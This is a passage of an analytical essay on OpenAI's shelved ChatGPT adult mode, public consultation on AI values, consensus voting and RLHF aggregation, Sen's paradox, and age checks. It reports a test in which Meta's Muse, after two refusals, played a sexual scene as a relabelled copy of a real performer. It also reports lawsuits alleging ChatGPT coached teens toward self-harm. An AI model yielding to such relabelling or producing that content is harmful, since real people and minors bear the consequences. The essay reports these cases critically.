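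The council's members were well qualified to assess these dangers. They included specialists in psychology, psychiatry, child development and the design of mental health technology, but no suicide prevention expert (Belanger, 2025, *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included*). They also had grounds for concern in lawsuits, at least eight of which accused ChatGPT of contributing to users' deaths, according to The Next Web. But these allegations were mostly unproven, and researchers had not tested whether erotic chat makes such deaths more likely, so the council was making an informed prediction.

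The council's unanimity is also weaker evidence about the value of adult freedom than about the risks. OpenAI had chosen the members for their knowledge of wellbeing, and none of those listed on its page has a background in sexual expression or censorship. If the company had also recruited a historian of obscenity law and a romance novelist, the council might have agreed just as firmly about dependence but disagreed about whether to launch.

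A later version of OpenAI's page lists six members of its well-being council instead of eight. *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council*, from Becker's Behavioral Health, reported that the original council included people from Stanford and Oxford, but neither university appears in the shorter list. The page gives no reason for the change, which may be unrelated to adult mode.

### Divided staff

OpenAI already knew about the dangers the council described. Its internal documents listed compulsive use, emotional overreliance, a drift towards more extreme or taboo content, and less time for friends and partners offline.

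The company planned to limit these risks by allowing erotic text but not erotic images, voice or video. A spokeswoman also cited the company's existing training against exclusive relationships and said it planned to monitor adult mode's long-term effects, good and bad.

Supporters of erotic chat inside OpenAI had both principled and commercial reasons. Officials said they were not comfortable banning sexual content for adults, and some staff likened the ban to past censorship. Altman had suggested that explicit content would probably increase growth and revenue. Other staff questioned whether an erotic chatbot fit OpenAI's stated mission of benefiting humanity. Supporters could appeal to the same mission, because Altman had called giving people "a lot of freedom" an important part of it.

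One critic, Ryan Beiermeister, was OpenAI's vice president of product policy, and her team wrote rules and safeguards for how people could use the company's products. The Journal's sources said she had told colleagues that she opposed adult mode. She also thought OpenAI's protections against child exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not reliably keep teenagers away from adult content.

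OpenAI dismissed Beiermeister in early January, after a leave of absence. According to the Journal's sources, a male colleague had accused her of sex discrimination. OpenAI praised her contributions and denied that her departure was related to concerns she had raised at the company. Beiermeister replied, "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Both statements appear in press summaries, including Thubron's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*.

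The published accounts don't establish whether her opposition to adult mode influenced OpenAI's decision to dismiss her, which OpenAI denies. Either way, the company lost one of the plan's best-placed internal critics in the same month that the council was objecting. Employees who knew of her views may have become more reluctant to voice their own, though several evidently kept talking to reporters.

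Another senior employee left partly because of the erotic chatbot. "AI shouldn't replace your friends or your family; you should have human connections," this person told the Financial Times, as quoted by Business Today (2026). Employees who object by resigning give up their jobs, and in this case the public learned of the objection only after the employee had left.

### Why OpenAI stopped

In early March 2026 OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson told Axios that the company wanted to focus on work that was "a higher priority for more users right now", such as making ChatGPT more intelligent and improving its personality. *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*, in Tom's Guide, quotes the statement, in which the company also reaffirmed the principle of "treating adults like adults". The Journal's unnamed sources said internal concerns and technical problems had contributed to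 the delay.

On 26 March the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shelved the plan indefinitely. The company confirmed that it was "on hold" and said it wanted long-term research into sexually explicit conversations and emotional attachment before deciding. Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot* reports that the company also said there was not yet enough "empirical evidence". OpenAI also wanted to abandon "side quests", and it announced the closure of its video app, Sora, the same week. *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that a spokesperson had "nothing further to add" when the news agency AFP asked for more.

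Two of the newspaper's sources also described pressure from investors, some of whom had asked why OpenAI would endanger its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside". Those investors had just seen xAI condemned worldwide because people used Grok to make fake sexual images of real people, including children. OpenAI was also preparing for a possible stock market listing.

The investors were probably right that the direct revenue would be small. The romantic and adult companion apps in Rijo's count earn roughly $326 million a year, at their rate in the first half of 2026. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion in 2025, according to a news agency report carried by LexisNexis. Even if ChatGPT had taken every customer from those apps, OpenAI's revenue would have risen by less than 2 percent. Adult mode might have earned more by attracting new subscribers or keeping existing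 ones, but nobody has published an estimate of how much.

OpenAI's public reasons and the reported ones could all be true, but they would lead to different decisions later. If the company stopped because staff had more urgent work, adult mode could return when they finish it. If OpenAI lacked evidence, it could revive the plan after a good study. But if it feared for its reputation, even a reassuring study might not change its decision.

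OpenAI also appealed to evidence late. Earlier in March it still intended to release adult mode and monitor the effects, but by the end of the month it wanted research before making any decision. It cited no new study to explain this large change in how much proof it required. Researchers knew almost nothing about the effects of erotic chatbots in March, and that had also been true in October.

Adult mode still had no launch date in September 2026, when Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the existing restrictions on erotic content remained in force. OpenAI has since focused on minors. It had already launched a separate ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 in August, and in November it announced new tools against child sexual abuse material. The Indian Express' *OpenAI introduces new image classifier, warning screens to tackle CSAM on ChatGPT*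 reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users, including teenagers, to harm themselves or others. Those lawsuits make an erotic product harder to defend, although a separate service for teenagers might eventually make looser rules for adults easier to justify.

### Who could stop it

Nobody outside OpenAI's management had a formal veto in any of these accounts, but several groups had other ways to influence the decision.

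| Participant | What they knew | What they argued | What they could do | Basis of the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, chief executive | The company's finances and its work on mental health | Adults should have more freedom; erotica could raise revenue | Announce a policy and a date without warning staff | His public posts; unnamed sources for the surprise to staff |
| Product leaders | How well age prediction was working | Launch once it improves | Set and move the date | Simo's public briefing |
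| Safety and policy staff | Past failures of moderation and a list of likely risks | Many feared dependence and access by minors; some staff saw the ban as censorship | Write rules, object or resign | Mostly unnamed sources and internal documents |
| Advisory council | Research on technology and mental health | Unanimously against the plan | Advise | OpenAI's page for its role; unnamed sources for its objections |
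| Engineers | The models produced forbidden scenes | The work was harder than expected | Show that the product was not ready | Unnamed sources |
| Investors | The lawsuits and the likely return | The upside did not justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation | Press management, which needed their money | Unnamed sources |

The Next Web suggested that lawsuits, investors and dissent within OpenAI were beginning to work as a corrective. There is a good case for this view, since OpenAI held back a product its own advisers considered dangerous, and did so before any user came to harm. Someone who cares mainly about the outcome may not mind that the council had no veto.

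But the council's objections alone did not stop the plan. OpenAI carried on after the January meeting and dropped it in March, by which time it also faced bad publicity, investors' doubts and unresolved engineering problems. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered most. The Next Web thinks the investors' objection may have been decisive. If so, users were protected largely because erotica looked unprofitable, and OpenAI might have gone ahead despite the same advice if investors had expected to make billions. Investors could also have stopped a harmless product because it embarrassed them.

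Altman's announcement also made the council's advice harder to follow. Before 14 October, OpenAI could have dropped the idea privately, as it had in 2024. Afterwards, the council was asking the company to break a public promise, and managers who agreed would have had to contradict their chief executive. If Altman had consulted the members at their first session, they could have told him which risks to study before he named a date.

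OpenAI still hasn't said publicly what finding would persuade it to launch, or how long the research should last. It could, for example, commit to a year-long study of adults who already use rival erotic chatbots, and say in advance how much extra dependence it would accept. Without a commitment like this, OpenAI could keep adult mode on hold forever by asking for more evidence, or release it after one encouraging study.

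Ordinary users had no formal part in the decision either. Adults who wanted erotic chat learned from a social media post that they would get it, then read in a newspaper that the plan had changed. Those who feared it learned only through leaks that OpenAI's advisers agreed with them.

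## Asking the public

In August 2025, seven weeks before Altman's post promising to allow erotica, OpenAI published a study in which about 1,000 people judged how its models should answer difficult requests, including requests for explicit stories. Anthropic and Meta have also consulted the public about their chatbots. These companies wanted something closer to a rule that a model could follow, whereas an ordinary opinion poll can show how many people disapprove of AI romance.

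### Open questions

The simplest method is to let people describe in their own words how AI should behave, then sort the answers by theme and count them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) did this in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, using answers from 1,500 English-speaking people in 75 countries. Another team had collected the answers in late 2023 for the PRISM dataset. Respondents wrote a few sentences of instructions to an imaginary model, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale recorded which values each person asked for, rejected or had mixed feelings about.

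Forty-nine percent of respondents asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. People disagreed most clearly about how human an AI should seem. Of the 229 who mentioned this, 57 percent wanted a human-like AI, 33 percent did not and the rest were ambivalent. One respondent wrote that "a false compassion would go a long way", while another worried that AI might "replace human relationships". Sixty people mentioned an AI that seeks a relationship with its user, and 43 of them wanted such an AI. Among those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65 percent were in favour and 23 percent were against.

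These figures don't measure how many people care about AI relationships, because nobody asked respondents about relationships and most wrote only about 40 words. Two researchers who coded the same sample of answers also agreed only moderately. The answers are more useful for seeing how people qualify their views. One respondent wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". A yes-or-no poll would probably count this person as an opponent of human-like AI, although they object only to making it the default.

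### Ranking a model's answers

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a study that asked people to judge models' answers to particular requests. A general wish for warmth or honesty doesn't tell a developer how a model should answer such requests. Researchers prepared prompts on which people might reasonably disagree, and models wrote four answers to each. Participants ranked the answers, explained their ranking and rated a list of things that a good answer might do. Each person reviewed five to 20 prompts. About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, and all could read English.

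OpenAI then gave its Model Spec to a reasoning model, which used it to rank the same answers. The model agreed with participants about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were concentrated in a few subjects, including political content and sexual or graphic content. Researchers and, separately, another model looked for changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreements. OpenAI's staff decided which changes to adopt.

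According to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *Collective Alignment*, the first sample prompt in OpenAI's post asked for a steamy novella about honeymooners in Santorini. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a vendor's summary of the study, reports that a large share of participants supported erotica for consenting adults, but "a large share" could mean 40 percent or 80 percent. OpenAI deferred the change, saying it needed more research and product work, and LLMBase, another summary, also reports the deferral. The company adopted some other proposals from the study but left its rule against erotica unchanged.

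OpenAI had good reason to be cautious about this result because, as it acknowledged, participants had judged erotica without considering children's safety or emotional reliance. Someone who ranked the explicit novella first might have ranked it last after learning how often OpenAI's age prediction mistook minors for adults. But OpenAI designed the study and could have told participants about these risks before they ranked anything.

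The rule that participants were indirectly testing also covered two subjects. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) lists the parts of the Spec behind the prompts, and one of them is "Don't respond with erotica or gore". A figure for agreement with that rule therefore combines views about erotica with views about gore.

Hitzig and colleagues, who work on the same project at OpenAI, published participants' reasons in January 2026. Participants had rated possible features of an answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and added features of their own. The dataset has about 15,000 of these rated features for 986 prompts. To test them, the researchers scored new answers against them and showed the answers to 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring answer a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected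 from guessing.

The ratings don't reliably predict what any one person will like. They are more useful for finding out what people disagree about, since a developer can see whether someone ranked a love scene last for being explicit or for being badly written.

### Voting on other people's proposals

In both of those studies, researchers drew the conclusions from the answers. Polis, a free online tool, lets participants propose rules and vote on one another's proposals. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who made the tool, report in *Polis* that people in Taiwan have used it to discuss how to regulate Uber and deal with sexual images shared without consent.

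An organiser posts a question and a few sample statements. Participants see one statement at a time and agree, disagree or pass, and they can add statements for others to vote on. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map that places people who vote alike close together, and uses the map to divide participants into two to five opinion groups. The software does not use religion or political party to form the groups, although people of one faith may end up together because they vote alike.

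Polis then calculates how well each statement does across the groups. For each group g, it estimates the share who agree with a statement:

P(g) = (1 + A) / (2 + N)

A is the number of people in the group who agreed, and N is the number who voted on the statement. The extra 1 and 2 smooth the estimate when there are few votes. With no votes the rate is one half, and a single vote in favour raises it to two-thirds instead of 100 percent. The group-informed consensus is the product of these rates across all the groups:

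C = P(1) × P(2) × … × P(k)

Because the formula multiplies the rates, low support in one group drags down the whole score.

### One vote with two winners

Suppose 1,000 people each vote on the same two rules for a chatbot, and Polis divides them into groups of 700 and 300.

| Rule | Agree in group of 700 | Agree in group of 300 | Agree overall | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erotic text on request | 560 (80%) | 60 (20%) | 620 (62%) | 561/702 × 61/302 ≈ 0.16 |
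| Erotic text only after the adult switches it on | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) | 600 (60%) | 421/702 × 181/302 ≈ 0.36 |

If the company counts total votes, erotic text on request wins by 20. If it uses the consensus score, the switch wins easily. Choosing the switch leaves 20 more people overall without the rule they agreed with, but halves that number in the smaller group, from 240 to 120. The company has to judge for itself whether that is a good exchange, because it can't determine this from the votes.

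The consensus score also gives every group the same influence, whatever its size. A group of 30 could defeat a proposal as easily as a group of 300. Some people will think this protects minorities, and others will think it lets minorities obstruct everyone else.

The result also depends on what the company does if no rule passes. Suppose a third rule, "never write erotic text", had the support of 80 percent of the smaller group and 20 percent of the larger one. It would also score about 0.16. If the company required a score of at least 0.5, all three rules would fail and it would presumably keep its existing policy. A company that already banned erotica would then keep the ban, although only 38 percent of participants had voted for it.

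### Anthropic's public constitution

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, used Polis to write a set of principles for a language model. They recruited 1,002 American adults who had heard of generative AI (Huang, Liao et al., *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024). The sample was representative of the country by age, gender, income and region. Participants added 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, irrelevant or unintelligible, which left 275.

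The software found two opinion groups, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers kept the statements with the highest consensus scores until they had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The lowest score that qualified was about 0.72, which with two groups means roughly 85 percent agreement in each. Both rules in the invented vote would have fallen far short of that.

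A cutoff this high removes most contested value questions. Huang and colleagues found that participants largely agreed with one another even before the cutoff was applied, with a median score of 0.70 across all 275 statements. But most of the high-scoring statements were ones few people would reject, such as rules that the AI should not sexually harass users and should promote good mental health. A chatbot that plays an adult's boyfriend could arguably follow both. None of the researchers' 21 sample statements mentioned romance or erotica. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, and much of the dispute over companionship is about such conflicts.

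Anthropic trained one model on the public's principles and an otherwise identical model on its own principles. The two did about equally well in mathematics and language, and people found them about equally helpful. The model trained on the public's principles showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, including disability. Anthropic later added a principle from the exercise to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. That principle concerns respect for the rights of disabled people, a subject that hardly anyone disputes.

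### Briefing and discussion

People can vote on Polis without knowing anything about the subject or hearing an argument against their view. Deliberative polling, developed by the political scientist James Fishkin, is meant to correct this. Organisers recruit and survey a representative sample, then give participants a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, and each group can put questions to experts. They then take the survey again. A control group takes both surveys without any discussion, so the organisers can tell whether opinions shifted because of the event or because of something in the news.

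Meta has used this method with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, and has held at least three such forums about AI.

| Date | Countries | Participants | Main questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 | What principles should guide how chatbots deal with users? |
| October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 | How personal and proactive should AI agents be, and how should they and users interact? |
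| November 2025 | India, United States | 503 | How should people use AI agents, and where are agents most valuable? |

Participants in the first forum discussed 38 proposals. NBC News' *Meta study says it hosted special event that shifted opinion on AI* reports that one issue was whether chatbots should be able to form romantic relationships with people. Participants in Spain and Brazil were strongly against it, according to the Behavioural Insights Team, a consultancy that helped to run the event. Their opposition is more informative than the same answer in a quick poll because they had heard arguments on both sides.

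The second forum covered human-like behaviour by AI agents. Stanford's notice of the results, *Meta Community Forum on Generative AI*, lists press coverage about public opinion on chatbots as romantic partners. Stanford CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* reports that participants wanted transparency and control. Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in the participating countries broadly supports personalised AI within limits. Someone can want an assistant that remembers her diet without wanting one that flirts, so this conclusion gives Meta little guidance on romantic chatbots.

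Broxmeyer (2024), in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, says Meta published the 2023 results so that other companies, researchers and governments could use them. Meta also promises to report periodically on how each forum affects its decisions. It asked people in four countries whether chatbots should have romances with humans, and strong opposition prevailed in two of them, Spain and Brazil. Meta has gone against that view, since Muse now offers romantic and sexual roleplay to adults. It may have had good reasons, such as different opinions elsewhere or a belief that adults should choose for themselves, but it owes the people it asked an explanation.

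### How training can hide a split

Developers also collect the public's preferences less visibly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, a program that scores answers, and then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

A common formula links the scores to people's choices. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

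1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Suppose the two groups from the invented vote compare an explicit love scene with one that ends before the sex. In the group of 700, 80 percent choose the explicit scene, compared with 20 percent in the group of 300. When the developer pools the choices, 62 percent favour the explicit scene, and the reward model scores it about 0.49 higher. The chatbot then learns to prefer explicit scenes. It may still write some milder ones after training, but nothing directs them to the people who want them.

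The gap would also be 0.49 if all 1,000 people were nearly indifferent and each chose the explicit scene 62 percent of the time. Either answer would then please almost everyone, whereas in the divided population the explicit scene puts off most of one group. A reward model trained only on the pooled choices cannot distinguish the two populations, because the percentages are the same.

Averaging ratings causes a similar problem. Hitzig and colleagues use the average rating of each criterion in the larger version of their scoring system. If half the participants rate "include explicit detail" at 8 and the other half at −8, the average is zero and the criterion has no effect on the score, as if nobody cared about it. The researchers warn that when people are split, any single score represents one compromise, and they released the individual ratings so that others could try other compromises.

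Another limitation of pairwise comparison matters more for erotica. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that comparisons do not record people's reasons or how strongly they feel, and cannot distinguish what an AI should do by default from what it should do if asked. The switch that won the consensus vote is a product setting, so a person comparing two love scenes cannot choose it. A developer could train separate reward models for different groups, but it would then have to find out which group each user belonged to, and asking users would be simpler than guessing.

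### Who takes part

All these exercises left out a large part of the public. Anthropic excluded people who had not heard of generative AI, OpenAI excluded people who could not read English, and both relied on people willing to join an online study. Larger samples would not correct this if the same kinds of people kept volunteering.

Sample size also matters when a vote is close. A random sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so a lead of 62 to 60 percent could easily be due to chance. A company that based its policy on that lead would be relying on a difference of 20 votes. The smaller group's dislike of erotic text on request is much clearer, because a gap between 80 and 20 percent is too large to be due to chance.

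Committed companion users are a small share of any representative sample, even though they have the most to lose. In the British survey by Kirk and colleagues, 4 percent of adults used AI for emotional or social purposes every day, or about 40 people in a sample of 1,000. Someone who would lose a companion counts the same in such a sample as someone who finds the idea slightly silly. A company could recruit extra companion users and report their answers separately. It should do the same for people who have quit, or the extra answers will come only from satisfied users.

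Defenders of these exercises can fairly reply that leaving the decision to the staff of one company in San Francisco would be even less representative. A thousand volunteers in 19 countries have more varied lives than those employees, and their answers are useful even if a better sample was possible.

### Whose country counts

Anthropic asked only Americans, and Huang and colleagues say the results may not reflect the views of people in other countries. OpenAI recruited participants from many countries but looked for preferences they shared. If most Dutch participants accept explicit fiction and most Kenyan participants do not, a combined figure doesn't reflect opinion in either country and depends on how many people the company recruited in each.

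The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025) treats the five countries in the 2024 forum as five independent deliberations. A developer could likewise set different defaults in different countries. That would respect national differences but disadvantage minorities within each country. A gay man in a country where most people condemn homosexuality might have a chatbot that writes love stories only about heterosexual couples. Many people who favour local defaults on explicitness would not accept that result, so they would also have to support some rights that no national majority can vote away.

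### Majorities and private conduct

A follower of Mill would object to asking the public at all, on the grounds that other people's opinions of an adult's harmless private conversation are irrelevant. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) makes the related point that Anthropic's experiment involves a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern everyone.

The consensus score partly answers this, because a statement had to do well in both groups. But it protects only minorities that the software recognises as groups. Thirty companion users whose votes on other subjects resemble everyone else's would be spread across the groups and outvoted in each. OpenAI found this kind of problem when it funded outside teams to experiment with public input. One team always found a few people who felt strongly that it was wrong to stop AI from answering certain questions, and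 majority voting produced rules they strongly disagreed with.

A better answer is to ask the public only about the parts of a policy that affect people other than the user. A parent has a legitimate interest in how well a company checks ages, and a much weaker one in what a 40-year-old stranger writes in private. Perfectionists would reject that division because they think a society's sexual culture affects everyone in it. The division also leaves some conflicts unresolved. The economist Amartya Sen proved that letting people decide their own private matters can conflict even with a preference that everyone shares.

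### Companies choose the questions and the answers

The companies controlled these exercises. Anthropic and its partner wrote the sample statements and set the cutoff. OpenAI selected the prompts and decided which proposals to adopt. At Meta's 2023 forum, an advisory committee chose the experts and the briefing materials, but NBC News reports that the names of the committee members and experts were not made public. Participants therefore could not check whether the experts had ties to Meta.

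OpenAI also says it is less likely to adopt a change the higher the change would rank among the Spec's rules. Public input therefore has the least influence on the highest-ranked rules, which users and operators are also least able to change. The ban on erotica was near the top of the ranking.

A company cannot reasonably be expected to follow every result. A thousand people who spent an afternoon ranking answers are not responsible for what happens to users, and they may not know about a legal risk or a technical fault. OpenAI and Anthropic both released their data, so outsiders can recount the votes under a different rule and dispute the company's interpretation. Even when a company rejects a result, publishing it and explaining why gives the public more influence than never asking.

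A company can easily use a public consultation for publicity if it decides how much the answers count only after seeing them. To avoid this, it could publish the options, the counting rule and the required majority before anyone votes. It could also ask about the value judgments that its own research cannot settle. OpenAI, for example, could have told its 1,000 participants how often its age checks failed, described the risks on both sides and asked how many minors mistaken for adults would be too many.

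## Letting adults choose, and checking who is an adult

In the invented vote, the rule that did best across both groups was a switch that left erotic text off until an adult turned it on. A developer that offers such a switch sets a cautious default and lets verified adults, or the operators who serve them, change it, so it doesn't have to decide whether erotic chat is good for people. OpenAI planned something close to this before it shelved adult mode. Meta's Muse has a looser version, in which adults get explicit chat by asking for it.

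### Designing the switch

Many people never change a default, so the choice of default has a large effect. In Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein's *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), people online imagined moving to a new state and deciding whether to donate their organs. Of those who had to opt in, 42 percent agreed to donate, while 82 percent of those who were donors by default chose to remain donors.

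The default may matter less for erotic chat, because people who want it will look for the setting. It probably matters more for features users hardly notice, such as the moderate warmth that made people most attached in the British trial. If a company asks adults before writing a sex scene but makes every assistant affectionate without asking, it lets them decide only about the feature they would have noticed anyway.

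A single switch also combines things that people may want separately. A novelist may want explicit scenes from an assistant that never flirts with her, while a widower may want affection without sex. A company could offer separate settings for romance, explicitness and themes such as violence. That would help people whose AI companions have introduced sexual violence without warning. But each extra setting adds to the company's record of a person's sexual preferences.

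Adults could set limits for themselves too. Someone who knows she depends on a companion might tell it to stop at midnight, but the limit will only help if she can't remove it immediately. British gambling sites must wait 24 hours before raising a customer's deposit limit, and a companion app could copy this. OpenAI's existing time controls, which it built for teenagers, are easier to get around. *ChatGPT for Teens*, by the American child-safety group Common Sense Media, reports that testers bypassed a parent's "Quiet Hours" by changing the device's time zone.

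Another option is to put erotic chat in a separate app. Parents could then block it by name, and the developer would need strict age checks only for people who wanted that app. But a user who wanted one companion for work, conversation and romance would have to split it between two apps. A developer could also leave such apps to operators, though AI Dungeon shows that the developer may still have to answer for what an operator's customers write.

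### Models for people who disagree

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways one model could serve people with conflicting values. An Overton pluralistic model sets out the range of reasonable answers in a single reply. A steerably pluralistic model takes on a particular perspective when asked. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

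Each suits a different task. If a user asks whether it is wrong to date a chatbot, an account of the main views is a good answer. That account would be useless to someone who wants a love scene, because she needs a model she can steer. A distributional model would serve her even worse. If it matched the invented vote, it would write 62 percent of its love scenes explicitly, regardless of who asked for them. That would annoy customers, though it could help a researcher simulate a survey.

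Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues proposed three tiers of control over how a model behaves in *The benefits, risks and bounds of personalizing the alignment of large language models to individuals* (2024). Governments set restrictions that nobody can change, companies add their own, and users personalise the model within what remains. The paper lists companionship among the benefits of personalisation and over-reliance among the risks. The framework specifies who decides, but not what a company should allow. Where the law permits erotic text, the company still has to decide whether to let users choose it.

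A company that wants to justify its product by appealing to adult choice should ask users what they want, at least about romance and sex, rather than infer it from their behaviour. A setting records a deliberate decision. A model that adapts to behaviour might become more possessive because a user stays longer when it is, even though she would never have chosen that from a menu.

### Sen's two readers

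Even perfect settings would leave a conflict between people who care what others do. The economist Amartya Sen's *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) shows how difficult this conflict can be, using the example of a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* that either a prude or a lewd man could read, or that could go unread.

The prude would most like nobody to read it. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for the lewd man to read it, because the lewd man would enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, because he enjoys the idea. His second choice is to read it himself, and his last is for nobody to read it, which he thinks would be a waste.

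| | Prude | Lewd man |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it |
| Middle | The prude reads it | The lewd man reads it |
| Worst | The lewd man reads it | Nobody reads it |

Sen considers how society could rank these outcomes while meeting two modest conditions. The Pareto principle requires society to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. Minimal liberty requires that each person decide at least one private matter, which here is whether he reads the book.

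Compare the prude reading it with nobody reading it. Only the prude's own reading is at stake, so his preference decides, and it is better that nobody reads it. Now compare the lewd man reading it with nobody reading it. The lewd man decides this one, and it is better that he reads it. But both men would rather the prude read it than the lewd man, so the Pareto principle puts the prude's reading above the lewd man's. If > means "is better than", the result is a cycle:

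prude reads > lewd man reads > nobody reads > prude reads.

Whichever outcome society picks, one of the two conditions requires ranking another outcome above it. Sen proved that no way of ranking outcomes can meet both conditions for every possible set of preferences.

The same problem that arises with a single copy of a book can arise when two people each have their own switch for erotic content in a chatbot. Suppose Dennis hates erotic chat but would rather endure it himself than have Carol use it, and Carol cares more about getting Dennis to loosen up than about using it herself. If each chooses freely, Dennis keeps his switch off and Carol turns hers on, though both would have preferred that Dennis turn his on and Carol keep hers off.

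Few people have preferences this odd, but the ways out of the paradox are still useful because each requires a view about whose objections should count. In later work, Sen favoured weakening the Pareto principle. A man may prefer that his neighbour not read a book and still not want society to act on that preference. If the two men's wishes about each other's reading don't count, the lewd man reads the book and the prude doesn't. A developer that followed Sen would have to decide which objections to ignore. Dennis would deny that he is just being nosy, because he thinks erotic chatbots degrade their users.

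Allan Gibbard (1974) suggested that people could waive their rights. The prude gives up his right not to read the book because otherwise the lewd man would read it, which the prude would like even less. Both men prefer this outcome to the lewd man reading it. But they would have to keep to the arrangement, and Sen objected that enforcing such bargains could mean policing what people read in private. Enforcing a similar bargain over chatbots could mean a company checking that Dennis was really using his erotic companion, which few people would want.

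Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights take some decisions out of society's hands and leave only the rest to collective choice. On his view, they don't help to rank outcomes for society. A settings page works similarly. There is no cycle because nobody ranks the outcomes for society, although people may end up with a result that they all like less than another. Nozick's answer also requires agreement about which decisions are private, and Dennis disputes that erotic chat is Carol's own business. A company that offers the switch has sided with Carol, perhaps rightly, so it shouldn't call the switch neutral.

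### People outside the chat

Some objections to other people's chats come from a personal stake rather than prudishness. Vanniall, the performer who tested whether Muse would play her, has such a stake when a stranger chats privately with a character he modelled on her.

Cole reported for the news site 404 Media in November 2026 that Muse refused twice before agreeing to a sexual scene with a "fictional" copy of Vanniall. After the first refusal, Vanniall, still posing as a fan, suggested that Muse research what the real Vanniall would normally agree to and let the character consent on that basis. Muse replied, "Her work boundaries aren't personal consent to this roleplay." It had already told the supposed fan that Vanniall was fighting AI deepfakes of herself.

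One performer and her helpers chose these prompts, so the test doesn't measure how often Muse does this. But it shows that a sensible refusal can fail as soon as a user changes the label.

The settled prohibition covers sexual images of real people. Text is a harder case, because people fantasise privately about celebrities without asking permission, and few would say that a diary entry wrongs anyone. But here a company supplies the fantasy to anyone who asks, and the fan said he wanted to practise for a real meeting. If he learned from Muse that the real woman welcomes every advance, she would bear the consequences at the next convention, and an adult's consent to his own risks can't justify that risk to her.

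A developer could forbid sexual roleplay as any identifiable living person and still allow novels and satire about public figures. Blocking names would not be enough, as the "fictional" Vanniall shows. The model would have to treat a copy as the real person if the user had asked for that person earlier in the conversation. Performers who are happy to appear could license their likeness and earn something from it.

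This rule would do little for people who aren't famous. If a man describes a colleague and calls her Anna, the model can't tell from the description that she is a real person. She can't have the conversation stopped either, because she doesn't know about it. The company can at least look for signs that he means someone real, such as a request to rehearse what he will say to her on Monday.

### Finding out who is an adult

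Adult settings also require a way of keeping minors out. The simplest check is to ask for a date of birth, but a 15-year-old can enter a false one. OpenAI therefore added age prediction in January 2026. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists some of the evidence the system uses, including how long an account has existed, the times of day when the user is active, and the user's stated age. If OpenAI isn't confident that someone is an adult, it applies the safer settings. Its description of the method doesn't include an error rate.

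Age Assurance Technology Trial's *Part E Age Inference*, from an Australian government-funded trial, treats guessing age from behaviour and account data as a separate method from age estimation. In age estimation, software judges age from physical traits, usually a face. Researchers have published much more about the accuracy of face checks. The trial's *Part D Age Estimation* (2025) reports more than 27,000 facial image tests, in which the best systems were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years. When the pass mark was an estimated age of at least 19, most systems accepted at least 92 percent of adults, but this figure does not measure how many 17-year-olds they also accepted.

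The average error in estimating age from a face varies widely between products and types of photograph. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) tested algorithms on official photographs for the US standards agency NIST, which has kept adding new algorithms. Among people aged 18 to 24, one algorithm was off by an average of 2.1 years on police mugshots, while another was off by 7.8 years on visa photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth and image quality. The Australian trial found some systems less accurate for non-white users and for women near the age limit, so applying the same rule to everyone could still send some groups for extra checks more often.

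Errors are most common near the age limit. The Australian report describes a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side, according to Biometric Update, a trade publication. For a limit of 18, that zone includes 16- and 17-year-olds, who are probably the minors most interested in erotic chat.

A company can reduce this problem with a buffer, as shops do when they ask anyone who looks under 25 for identification. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the best algorithm for such a check in May 2026 wrongly passed 1.7 percent of minors, plus or minus one percentage point. But most 20-year-olds will fail the check and have to prove their age in another way.

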